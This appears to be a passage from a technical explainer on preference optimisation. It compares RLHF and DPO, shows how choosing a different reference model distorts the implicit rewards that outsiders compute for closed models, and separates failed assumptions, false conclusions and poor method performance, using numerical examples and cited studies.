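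Reports on large training runs rarely test the assumptions separately. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes combining reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in one training stage, with rule-based rewards for some tasks and a reward model with written criteria for others. Its developers found that the best penalty strength varied by subject and mathematics could benefit from a weak penalty or none. These results are useful evidence about training at scale, but they don't test whether people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model or whether the policy reached its predicted optimum.

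Closed models are harder still to test, because outsiders usually lack the reference model, $\beta$ and the probabilities of complete answers. Substituting another reference model $\pi'$ changes the implicit reward to

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi'(y\mid x)} = \hat r(x,y) + \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi'(y\mid x)}.$$

The last term depends on the answer, so it does not cancel within a pair. In the three-answer example at $\beta = 1$, a researcher who assumed that the reference model gave every answer the same probability would compute reward gaps of 0.49 and 0.59, when the true gaps are both 1. The policy would seem to fail the test even though it is exactly optimal. Outsiders can still sample a closed model's answers and measure their quality, but they can't tell from this whether training reached the predicted optimum.

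### Three different conclusions

Showing that an assumption is false does not show that the theorem's conclusion is false, and showing that the conclusion is false does not show that the method works badly. Critics of preference optimisation sometimes treat these three claims as one.

A theorem's conclusion can hold even when one of its assumptions fails. For example, the three annotators whose majority preferences form a cycle violate the Bradley-Terry model. But if the reward model and the policy were flexible enough, RLHF and DPO would still be equivalent on their labels, because both would return the reference model's probabilities.

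When DPO and RLHF are not equivalent, that alone doesn't show which method is worse. Shi and colleagues construct two cases that meet the same condition on what the reward model and policy can represent. In one, DPO learns equal rewards and leaves the policy at the reference model, while RLHF moves the policy away from it and achieves higher true reward. In the other, RLHF moves the policy about twice as far as DPO does and achieves lower true reward.

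A method can also work well when a supposed requirement is not met. Yang and colleagues found that their condition for equivalence failed on 45.5% of pairs, but DPO still raised the model's length-controlled win rate from 13.5% to 25.1% with the original judge. Even if their argument about equivalence were right, it would not show that DPO was a poor method for this model.

Poor results don't refute the assumptions either. With $\beta = 100$ in the three-answer example, every assumption can hold and the policy can match the predicted optimum exactly, but the average reward rises only from 0.700 to 0.706 because the developer chose too strong a penalty.
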